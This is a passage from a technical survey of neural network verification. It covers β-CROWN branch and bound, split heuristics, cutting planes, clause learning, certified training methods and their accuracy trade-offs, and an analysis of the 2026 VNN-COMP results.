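- **Regions with diagonal edges.** Boxes follow such edges poorly, so a search can go on splitting boxes that stick out of the region. Yarbrough and colleagues solve small LPs over the true region in every case, as in their docking example. On their hardest region, this reduced branching by a factor of 47.
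- **Relational properties.** Fukuda and colleagues split on whether a neuron's value is larger in the first run of the network or in the second. On 817 problems, this outperformed splits on individual neurons in both time and number solved. It remains incomplete, because knowing the sign of the difference does not make the ReLU linear. If z is larger in the first run by 1, the outputs may differ by anything from 0 to 1.

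### β-CROWN: splits as multipliers

Linear bound propagation is fast enough to check many cases, but its basic form ignores the condition z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 that each split adds. It only replaces the ReLU with the matching linear piece, so it still optimises over the whole input box.

In the leaf of the running example where z1 and z2 are both non-negative, y = z1 + z2 = 2x1. Minimising 2x1 over the whole square gives -2, at x1 = -1, but no input in the leaf has a negative x1, so the true minimum in the leaf is 0.

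Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, fix this by giving each split condition a multiplier β ≥ 0, as in LP duality. In this leaf β1z1 and β2z2 are never negative, so subtracting them can't raise the expression:

```
y ≥ z1 + z2 - β1 z1 - β2 z2
  = (2 - β1 - β2) x1 - (β1 - β2) x2
  ≥ -|2 - β1 - β2| - |β1 - β2|
```

| β1 | β2 | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | -2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | -1 |
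| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | -1 |

Every row is a valid bound, and multipliers of 1 give the exact minimum. Including the multipliers in back-substitution only changes the coefficient g of each split neuron. For an upper bound, the algorithm adds β to g if the split is z ≥ 0 and subtracts β if it is z ≤ 0. It then optimises the multipliers and the α-CROWN slopes together by gradient steps. If l and u are fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as an LP with all the split conditions.

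The multipliers also detect empty cases. Suppose we restrict x1 in the example to [0.1, 1]. Both neurons are still unstable, but they can't both be off, because z1 + z2 = 2x1 ≥ 0.2. In the case where both are supposedly off, the network outputs 0, and with a common multiplier β the upper bound is

y ≤ 0 - β(z1 + z2) = -2βx1 ≤ -0.2β.

As β grows, this bound falls without limit, which is possible only if the case contains no input. Without such a test for empty cases, branch and bound with plain CROWN is incomplete, and earlier GPU verifiers had to call an LP solver to finish.

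Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 robustness properties of a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour each:

| Verifier | Average time | Average number of branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP solver, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| CROWN on a GPU, no split conditions | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

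BaBSR and FSB, explained below, are rules for choosing which neuron to split. The LP-based verifier spent about 2.3 seconds per branch and β-CROWN about 0.4 milliseconds, so β-CROWN could search a much larger tree in the same time.

A verifier can also stop the search early, because the worst bound among the current leaves is valid for the whole region. This bound is often better than the one from a single computationally heavy relaxation. On one handwritten-digit classifier, β-CROWN proved 70.5% of the images robust, taking an average of 21 seconds per image. A semidefinite verifier proved 43.4% robust and needed more than 20 hours per image. Attacks showed that at most 76.5% of the images were robust.

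### Choosing which neuron to split

Splitting a neuron that barely affects the output produces two cases, each about as hard as the original. The best neuron to split is the one that minimises the remaining search, but finding it could take longer than the search itself.

BaBSR, a rule from Bunel and colleagues, estimates how much each split would improve the bound. In the backward pass for an upper bound, an unstable neuron with a positive coefficient g adds the constant -slg, where s is the slope of the triangle's upper side. Fixing the neuron removes this term. BaBSR scores each neuron by combining the term's size with a correction for the neuron's bias, then picks the neuron with the highest score. A single backward pass gives all the scores. In the running example, both neurons score 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, so either is a reasonable first choice.

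The estimate ignores the effect of a split on earlier layers, and Bunel and colleagues warn that it is unreliable when all the scores are close to zero. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) therefore uses the scores only to select a few candidates. It then computes bounds for both cases of each candidate and chooses the candidate that improves the bounds most. In the table above, this cut the average time by almost half.

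Other rules are learned from experience or look further ahead. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) trains a graph neural network to imitate strong branching, a slow rule that tests candidate splits before choosing one. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on a deeper CIFAR-10 network, an LP-based verifier with this learned rule needed an average of 132 branches instead of 401, and its time-outs fell from 39% to 4%. *Learning to Split* (2025) trains its rule with reinforcement learning. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) simulates future splits and treats FSB as the special case that looks only one level deep.

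None of these rules can make a proof wrong. A learned rule that chooses badly makes verification slower, but the two cases still cover the original problem and each still needs a valid bound.

### Cutting planes

Tighter relaxations reduce the number of splits. β-CROWN's multipliers apply to conditions on single neurons. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, which extends these multipliers to any linear inequality, including those that involve several neurons and the on/off variables δ from the MILP encoding.

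The joint inequality from the previous section, a1 + a2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2, shows the effect. If we give it a multiplier γ between 0 and 1, the root bound in the running example becomes

y ≤ (1 - γ)(x1 + 2) + γ(x1 + 1) = x1 + 2 - γ ≤ 3 - γ.

A multiplier of 0.5 is enough to prove the property without any splits, and a multiplier of 1 gives the exact maximum.

GCP-CROWN gets its inequalities from a general-purpose MILP solver and uses them in its GPU search. *Clip-and-Verify* reports that these inequalities raised the share of properties proved on the oval22 benchmark from 66.7% to 83.3%. The average time per proved property also rose, from 29 to 64 seconds.

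General-purpose solvers don't use the structure of the network and struggle with large ones. BICCOS, the method of *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), instead derives cuts from cases that the search has already proved. Suppose it has proved the case where neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off. A counterexample can't have this combination, so it must satisfy

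δ1 + δ2 + (1 - δ3) ≤ 2.

By itself, this cut excludes only a case the verifier has already finished, but it becomes useful if the verifier can drop some of the conditions. In the running example, the proof for "z1 on, z2 off" also works without the condition on z1, because z2 ≤ 0 alone gives a bound of 2. The shorter cut δ2 = 1 then applies everywhere in the tree. On oval22, BICCOS proved the same 83.3% as GCP-CROWN in half the time.

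### Learned clauses and reused conflicts

The same information can be written as a logical clause, such as "neuron 1 is off, or neuron 2 is off, or neuron 3 is on". SAT solvers have long learned such clauses from failed cases, and Reluplex and Ehlers' solver adopted the technique.

NeuralSAT builds its whole search around clause learning. It assigns on/off states to neurons, derives any further states that the clauses force, and uses bounds to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If none is possible, it records a new clause. With the clause above, once neurons 1 and 2 are on, NeuralSAT can set neuron 3 to on without computing any bounds. If the search stops making progress, NeuralSAT restarts it but keeps the clauses. It also solves small MILPs to find neurons that are stable even though the bounds failed to show it.

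On 2,058 competition problems, Duong and colleagues' tool, NeuralSAT, proved 1,296 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,298. NeuralSAT used the same settings throughout, while α,β-CROWN's were tuned for each benchmark. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of NeuralSAT's clause learning, because the tools differ in many other ways.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, measured one benefit directly by carrying clauses over from one query to the next. A clause remains valid if the new query has the same network and its input region and set of forbidden outputs both lie inside the old ones. Any counterexample to the new query is then also a counterexample to the old one, so it must obey the old clauses.

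Searching for the largest safe radius around an image produces many such queries. Clauses learned at one radius also apply at smaller radii, but may fail at larger ones. In tests on 1,000 handwritten digits, reusing clauses reduced the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of radii found within the time limit from 160 to 185. In another test, the verifier repeatedly halved the input region of a spacecraft controller. Each half lies inside its parent, so it inherits all the parent's clauses. The relative gain was larger here, with the average time falling from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

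### Clipping away what is already proved

A linear bound that doesn't prove the property on a whole case may still prove it on part of the case. The verifier can then remove that part and tighten l and u on the rest. In the running example, this is the same calculation as Ehlers' trick of assuming the property is violated, which lowered the bound to 2.4 without any splits.

*Clip-and-Verify* uses linear conditions in two ways throughout the search. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box with a simple formula for each coordinate. Complete clipping tightens the bounds of individual neurons by optimising one multiplier at a time. Neuron splits also supply linear conditions. For example, the split z1 ≥ 0 translates into x1 + x2 ≥ 0.

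Refreshing l and u in this way is much faster than running bound propagation again. For one network, it took 0.3 seconds per case instead of 10. Many GPU verifiers instead compute these bounds once at the root and keep them, which leaves the triangles larger than necessary in every later case.

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Cases with complete clipping | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
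| lsnc (stability of controllers) | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys (database and networking systems) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of cases on lsnc by 96% but the time by only 27%, because it makes each case slower. On nn4sys, the extra work took more time than it saved, while relaxed clipping reduced the time to 1,194 seconds. On harder problems, the smaller tree can determine whether the search finishes in a reasonable time. The search for one quadrotor controller was unfinished after three days without clipping, but took about 22 hours with complete clipping.

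### Skipping levels of the tree

Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound after every split, although the first few bounds can often be expected to fail. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies several splits at once. The method moves down a path in steps of increasing size until it reaches a case it can prove, then uses binary search to find the shallowest provable case on that path. The branches off this path still need their own proofs.

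This works best if bounds only improve further down a path. An LP with fixed triangles guarantees that, but α,β-CROWN doesn't, because it optimises its slopes again in each case. Ren and colleagues found that the bound never got worse on 97% to 99% of the paths for four networks, and on 72% for a fifth. A bound that gets worse slows verification but can't produce a false proof. The method reduced the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

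### How the tree grows

Each additional unstable neuron can double the size of the tree. At 0.4 milliseconds per branch, β-CROWN can check about 8 million branches in an hour, roughly the number in a full tree with 22 levels of splits. A verifier twice as fast can search only one more level in the same time.

Real trees are usually much smaller than the limit of 2^k leaves, because the verifier settles most cases long before it has fixed every neuron. Tree size depends on how many neurons it must split before the bound is tight enough. Ren and colleagues report tree sizes from 163 to 2,535 for their five networks.

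That number can grow with the network even when each part is easy. Take 50 copies of the running example, each with its own two inputs, and add their outputs. The network has 100 unstable neurons, its true maximum is 100, and its triangle bound is 150. To prove that the sum is at most 125, the search must lower the bound from 3 to 2 for at least 25 copies on every path. Doing this for one copy takes three leaves, so the tree has at least 3^25 leaves, or about 850 billion. At β-CROWN's speed, processing them would take around 12 years.

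Clipping at the root doesn't help here because, although a violation requires the 50 values of x1 to add up to more than 25, any single one of them can still be -1. Adding one copy of the joint inequality for each pair of neurons lowers the root bound to 100, so the proof needs no splits.

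## Training networks so that they can be verified

The way a network is trained strongly affects how many unstable neurons a verifier has to split. Certified training sets the weights so that a verifier's bounds are tight.

### Why a robust network can be hard to verify

Adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst inputs that an attack finds, usually makes the network harder to attack but not easier to verify. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, compared CIFAR-10 networks trained in three ways for a perturbation radius of 2/255. They used interval arithmetic to bound each neuron:

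| Training | Always on | Always off | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against attacks | 15.2% | 19.3% | 65.5% |
| On a mixture of attacks and intervals (SABR) | 34.3% | 62.0% | 3.67% |
| On interval bounds | 25.6% | 73.2% | 1.18% |

Some neurons in the first row may look unstable only because the interval bounds are loose. Mao and colleagues give a share of about 1%, which fits networks like the one in the last row.

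Large weights are a major cause of loose bounds. Müller and colleagues found that most affine layers widen an interval by a factor of between 10 and 100. ReLUs narrow the intervals, but often by only about half. Even if each affine layer widened an interval by only a factor of 10 and each ReLU then halved it, six layers would widen it by a factor of more than 15,000.

A variant of the running example shows what training can do about this. Let

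y = ReLU(x1 + wx2) + ReLU(x1 - wx2),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The original network has w = 1. The true maximum is 2 for every w, but interval arithmetic gives 2 + 2w and the triangle relaxation gives 2 + w. To prove that y is at most 2.5, intervals need w ≤ 0.25 and triangles need w ≤ 0.5. Lowering w makes the proof possible, but it also changes the function. At (0, 1) the output equals w, so it falls from 1 to 0.25, although the original network already had the property.

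### The training objective

Let θ stand for all the weights and biases, t for the correct class of a training input x, and X(x) for the box of radius ε around x. Robust training aims to solve a min-max problem:

```
minimise over θ:  average over (x, t) of
                  [ maximum over x' in X(x) of loss(f(x'), t) ]
```

The usual loss is the cross-entropy, ln(1 + sum over j ≠ t of exp(yj - yt)), which is small when the correct class's score, yt, is far above the others. The inner maximisation is a verification problem, and training would have to solve it for every example each time the weights change.

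Adversarial training replaces the inner maximum by the loss at an input that an attack found, which is a lower bound. Certified training uses an upper bound instead. If a verifier has proved that the margin over each wrong class j is at least m'j, then

```
attack loss  ≤  worst-case loss  ≤  ln(1 + sum over j ≠ t of exp(-m'j))
```

The right-hand side is the certified loss. Gradient descent can reduce it because bound propagation consists of ordinary arithmetic on the weights.

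Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a constant score of 2.5 and the only wrong class the score y from the original running example. The true maximum of y is 2, so the smallest margin is 0.5 and the worst-case loss is 0.47. Interval arithmetic bounds y by 4, which gives a margin of -1.5 and a certified loss of 1.70. An attack that stops at a point where y = 0 finds a loss of only 0.08. Adversarial training with this attack would barely change the weights, while interval training would change them considerably.

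### Interval training

Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that interval arithmetic, despite its loose bounds, works well for training. Their loss is

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 - κ) × (certified loss).

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. It then gradually lowers κ to 1/2 and raises ε to its target. The gradual increase in ε proved necessary. Setting the target above the radius used in testing often gave better results.

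Training with interval bounds is fast. On a small handwritten-digit network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds, 8.5 seconds with adversarial attacks and about two minutes with Wong and Kolter's dual bound.

Training also makes the bounds much tighter. On digits with ε = 0.3, interval bounds alone left 8.21% of the test images misclassified or unproved, compared with 8.05% for a MILP solver. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 68.44% and 67.96% at ε = 8/255. At ε = 2/255 they were 55.88% and 49.98%, so a stronger verifier still helped at the smaller radius.

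### Mixing attacks with intervals

Interval training often restricts the network more than robustness requires, as with w in the example. SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, therefore applies interval arithmetic to only a small part of the input region:

1. Run an attack to find an input with a high loss.
2. Place a small box around it, with a radius that is a fixed fraction of ε, and shift the box if necessary so that it lies inside the original region.
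3. Compute the certified loss on the small box and use it for training.

In the original running example, an attack might find the point (1, 0). A box of radius 0.05 is then centred at (0.95, 0), and interval arithmetic on this box gives y ≤ 2.1. This bound is close to the true maximum of 2, whereas interval arithmetic on the full square gives a bound of 4. SABR becomes adversarial training when the fraction is zero and interval training when it is one.

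The loss on the small box is no longer an upper bound on the loss over the whole region. This doesn't affect soundness, because a verifier checks the full region after training, but that verifier has to be good. As Müller and colleagues reduced the size of the box, the share of images that intervals could verify fell quickly, while the share that branch and bound could verify rose at first. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached 79.2% standard accuracy (on unaltered images) and 62.8% certified accuracy, compared with 66.8% and 52.9% for an improved version of interval training.

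MTL-IBP, a method from 2024, mixes the two losses directly: p × (certified loss) + (1 - p) × (attack loss), where p is between 0 and 1. The certified loss covers the full region, but a small p limits its influence.

Set-based training uses zonotopes instead of intervals. The verifier CORA implements it on a GPU, carrying the zonotopes for many training inputs through the network at once. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of networks produced by ordinary, interval and set-based training. The benchmark gives verifiers about 30 seconds per problem, to reward training that makes verification fast.

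The methods are hard to rank because each has settings that trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four methods with the same budget and compared the whole range of trade-offs. At small radii, SABR tended to give the best standard accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the differences were modest, and plain interval training was among the best choices for high standard accuracy.

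### The paradox of certified training

Tighter relaxations should train better networks, since they demand fewer unnecessary changes. In the variant of the running example, triangles would allow w = 0.5 where intervals require 0.25. In practice, the loosest relaxation often wins. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same digit network with five relaxations and ε = 0.3:

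| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous? | Low sensitivity? | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN with interval bounds for l and u | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% |

The tightness score measures how much each relaxation can prove about an ordinarily trained network over a range of radii. hBox treats affine layers and stable neurons exactly and uses intervals only for unstable neurons, so its bounds are never looser than interval bounds. With a perfect optimiser, training with hBox would therefore do at least as well as training with intervals. It did worse, which suggests that the problem is in the optimisation, and Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes.

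Some bounds are discontinuous in the network's weights, so a small change in a weight can make them jump. For example, ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x in [-1, 1] has a true minimum of 1 for any w between -1 and 1. For w just below 0, CROWN uses the lower line a ≥ 0 and gives the correct bound of 1. For w just above 0, it switches to a ≥ z and gives a bound of about 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump.

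**Sensitivity.** Even without jumps, the loss can be a complicated function of the weights, with many poor local optima. The slope u/(u - l) contains a division, and its result enters further divisions in later layers. If the first layer's weights shift by δ times a fixed direction, interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ, whereas zonotope and CROWN bounds are ratios of polynomials. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the degree of these polynomials can be as high as 60,000.

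The best evidence for the first cause is a controlled experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues artificially loosened the interval bounds, by a constant amount in one version and by an amount that jumped as the bounds changed in others. The versions with jumps were always at least as tight as the constant version. At one setting, the constant version reached 80.0% certified accuracy, while a version with very frequent jumps reached 57.0%. A version with few jumps reached 81.8%, so occasional discontinuities seem harmless.

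The evidence that sensitivity harms training is less direct. Zonotope bounds are continuous but highly sensitive, and training with them worked poorly on all the datasets. However, CROWN with interval bounds for l and u is both discontinuous and sensitive, yet it beat zonotopes in all six comparisons, so knowing whether a relaxation has each fault isn't enough to predict the ranking. Modifying the relaxations to remove one fault at a time often made another property worse, and none of the modified relaxations beat intervals.

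### Attempts to remove the paradox

If a rough loss is the problem, smoothing it should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at θ by its average over random changes to θ. This average is continuous and differentiable even where the original loss jumps. (Unlike randomized smoothing, this adds noise to the weights, and only during training.) Their first method estimates the gradient by comparing losses at pairs of randomly shifted weights. The table gives certified accuracy for a small network, measured with branch and bound in every case:

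| Dataset and ε | Intervals, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | Intervals, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, CROWN beats intervals in every row, which supports the explanation. But the reversal is partly due to intervals doing worse with smoothing, and interval training without smoothing is still the best choice at the two larger radii.

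A second method averages gradients at two shifted points and runs up to 40 times faster. On a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters, it reached 72.64% standard and 59.34% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 70.60% and 56.36% for MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP reaches 78.82% and 63.24% on a network with 17.2 million parameters, a size at which CROWN bounds are too slow for training. Interval bounds are therefore still central to all the leading methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

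### The price in accuracy

An image file typically stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. When these values are scaled to between 0 and 1, a radius of 2/255 lets each one change independently by up to two steps, or 0.8% of the range. A radius of 8/255 allows 3.1%. Both changes are hard to see, and a later section discusses whether such small regions matter for safety. Digit classifiers can tolerate much larger radii, such as ε = 0.3 (about 76 steps), because their images are nearly black and white.

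Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, which supply the competition's "challenging certified training" benchmark. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
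| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Training aimed to make these networks easy to verify, but 2,994 of the 60,000 checks still timed out. The time-outs make the first two rows difficult to compare. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but up to 74.6% of the images could be safe if the property holds in all its timed-out checks, compared with 72.6% for the normal network.

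Since 2018, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255 has risen by 16 percentage points from the 50.0% that Gowal and colleagues reported. At 8/255 it has risen by only about 3.5 points, from 32.0%. Published results may be somewhat too high, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method did worse.

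Networks without certificates are far more accurate. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have exceeded 99% accuracy for years. At a radius of 8/255, the certified networks reach about 57% standard accuracy and 35% certified accuracy, while the leaderboard model mentioned in the first section reaches 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack. The comparison is uneven because top leaderboard models are usually much larger and train on extra data.

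### Is the gap inherent?

In principle, a network can be both accurate and certifiable with interval bounds. Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that networks certified with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This is compatible with the limit that Mirman and colleagues proved, because even a very close approximation can violate a property that allows no margin of error. But the proof only shows that suitable weights exist, not that training can find them or that the network would be of a practical size.

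Several methods end up with nearly the same certified accuracy at 8/255, but this seems to be a limit of interval-based training rather than of the task. SortNet, a different kind of network whose architecture limits how much its outputs can change, did better at this radius, with 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy in 2022 figures quoted by Müller and colleagues. It did worse than SABR at 2/255.

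Making a classifier robust probably lowers its accuracy somewhat, because it can no longer use fine image details that are informative but easy to alter. This loss seems modest, since the leaderboard model's standard accuracy is only about 6 points below that of ordinary classifiers. The certified networks are more than 40 points below, so most of the gap appears to come from current training and verification methods, and from their restriction to smaller networks. This inference depends on the leaderboard model being about as robust as it appears under attack.

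## How far verification reaches on realistic networks

Few deployed networks have gone through certified training, so verifiers also need to handle networks trained without verification in mind. The annual competition VNN-COMP provides the best public record of how well verifiers do on a wide range of networks.

### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. The main track had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the person who proposes a benchmark chooses all three. The time limits usually add up to at most six hours per benchmark.

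The organisers ran the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Teams could choose a machine with 64 processor cores and no GPU, or one of two machines with a single GPU. Ten teams chose a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Speed earned no extra points. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers gave every benchmark equal weight by scaling the scores so that the best tool on each received 100.

| Tool | Score | Proved | Counterexamples | Settled |
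|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 (94%) |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 (92%) |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 (79%) |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 (78%) |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 (46%) |

SuperSimple, the minimal baseline, came ninth. About two thirds of its answers were counterexamples, which are often much easier to find than proofs. α,β-CROWN also settled all 245 problems in a smaller extended track.

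Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines methods from the previous sections, including zonotopes, MILPs, optimised slopes and branch and bound on a GPU. Its results are also close to those of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on the hard image benchmarks. On CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 problems and Vibecheck settled 158. On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN settled 177 and Vibecheck settled 178. This suggests that the remaining failures come mostly from the methods, not from a lack of programming effort.

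α,β-CROWN failed on 209 problems in the main track, including one that it answered wrongly. Five image-classification benchmarks account for 190 of these failures, and 77 come from the vision transformers alone.

### What a success rate of 94% measures

The 94% rate depends on the choice of problems. Nearly a third of them, 1,080, come from safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all of these. Without safeNLP, its rate falls to 91%, and SuperSimple's falls from 46% to 32%.

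Other proposers made their benchmarks harder by removing easy problems. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN can verify. The proposer of the "challenging certified training" benchmark sorted the test images by how long α,β-CROWN took on them in the runs described in the previous section, then chose ten problems for each network, including three that had timed out. α,β-CROWN had settled 95% of the full test sets, but it settled only 63% of the benchmark, where it had about six minutes per problem.

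The size of the regions varies just as much. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, the classifier must still recognise an object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems, but this is little evidence of how the classifier would perform if a robot's camera moved by a centimetre.

Benchmark proposers also simplify the networks. The object-detection benchmark replaces the main part of YOLOv2, a well-known detector, with a much smaller network and uses images of only 52 × 52 pixels. The property requires that at least one predicted box still detect the right object. α,β-CROWN settled 66 of 72 problems.

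The competing teams vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and they can tune their tools for each one. α,β-CROWN's team proposed seven of the 24. This may have helped the tool, although in several of the seven the team removed problems that its own methods solved easily.

### Size, inputs and region

The competition results confirm that size is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Input region | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
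|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Up to most of the operating range | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Square with sides of length 4 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Small ranges | 20 of 21 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | From one pixel to all pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 on every input | 123 of 200 |

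VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN proved every VGG16 property and failed on more than a third of the transformer problems. Some VGG16 specifications allow only one pixel to change, so the set of inputs to check has at most three dimensions even though the network has 150,528 inputs. The benchmark's description does not give the radius of the changes. Tools also had more time for VGG16, with an average of 20 minutes per problem compared with 100 seconds per transformer problem.

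The ACAS Xu regions are far larger in relative terms, but the networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input box instead of the neurons. Splitting the input box also helps with large networks that have few inputs, such as the benchmark's lattice networks, which compute their output by taking minimums and maximums of linear functions. These networks all have two inputs, although the largest have 67 million parameters, most of which are zero.

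With 3,072 inputs, splitting the box is no longer practical, so the verifier needs good bounds over the whole region. The bounds for transformers are poor, for reasons explained below. On this benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Nobody has explained the difference. The proposers had removed images on which attacks succeeded, so there are few known counterexamples that could expose a wrong proof.

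### Depth, unstable neurons and memory

Bounds get looser as they pass through more layers, and better relaxations slow this but don't stop it. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) used interval arithmetic for some of the bounds inside digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, then compared the resulting output bounds with those from CROWN alone. The two sets of bounds differed by up to 5.6 for the network labelled as having four layers, and by up to 792 for the one labelled as having six.

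Unstable neurons can make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. The ReluSplitter benchmark uses this to create difficult problems from old ones. To see how this can work, take a neuron that is always on, with z between 0.6 and 1, so that a = z. The expression

0.8 + ReLU(z - 0.8) - ReLU(0.8 - z)

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. A verifier now has to relax or split two neurons where it previously had an exact equation. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 problems in this benchmark, while SuperSimple, which never splits, settled 52.

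Difficulty depends on more than the number of unstable neurons. One benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas as networks, much like the construction in the section on exact encodings. These networks have up to 700 ReLUs, and four tools settled all 100 problems. A benchmark on the stability of a quadrotor controller has a network with just 275 parameters and six inputs, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties.

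Memory is a separate limit, because a verifier that runs out of it produces no bound. The network's weights often account for only a small part of the memory used. α-CROWN optimises a separate slope for each neuron, for each bound it computes and for each case it handles in parallel. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that the six-layer digit classifier has about 1.5 MB of weights, while its slopes take up about 1.5 GB during branch and bound. One of the competition's vision transformers has 0.3 MB of weights and needed about 1 GB of memory.

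### Spreading a verifier over several GPUs

Companies train large models on many GPUs because the weights don't fit on one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two of these multi-GPU training techniques to α,β-CROWN.

Tensor parallelism gives each GPU a part of every weight matrix and has it do the corresponding part of the calculation. In bound propagation, this also splits the coefficient matrices that the verifier carries back from the output to the input. The largest test network had 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, or about a billion weights. CROWN needed 26.8 GB of memory on one GPU and 13.5 GB per GPU on two.

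The saving makes the bounds looser for deeper networks. Computing l and u for each neuron with CROWN would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step, so the program uses interval arithmetic inside the divided layers. This caused the errors of up to 792 mentioned above. The bounds remain valid but are too loose to prove much.

The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage, so each GPU keeps part of every weight matrix. The GPUs assemble the full matrix just before computing a layer and delete it immediately afterwards. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU. For networks with layers of 4,096 or 8,192 neurons, peak memory on each GPU fell by 34% to 39%.

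It saved no memory in branch and bound, where the slopes take up most of the memory and every GPU still stores all of them. For the six-layer digit classifier, memory per GPU rose slightly, from 1,537 to 1,541 MB. The same happened with a CIFAR-100 network that has about 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore say the next step is to divide the slopes.

All of these tests used two GPUs. The second technique should gain less from each additional GPU, because it doesn't split the coefficient matrices. More memory lets a verifier start on a larger network, but it doesn't tighten any bounds, so whether the verifier can prove anything still depends on its relaxations.

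### Attention multiplies uncertain quantities

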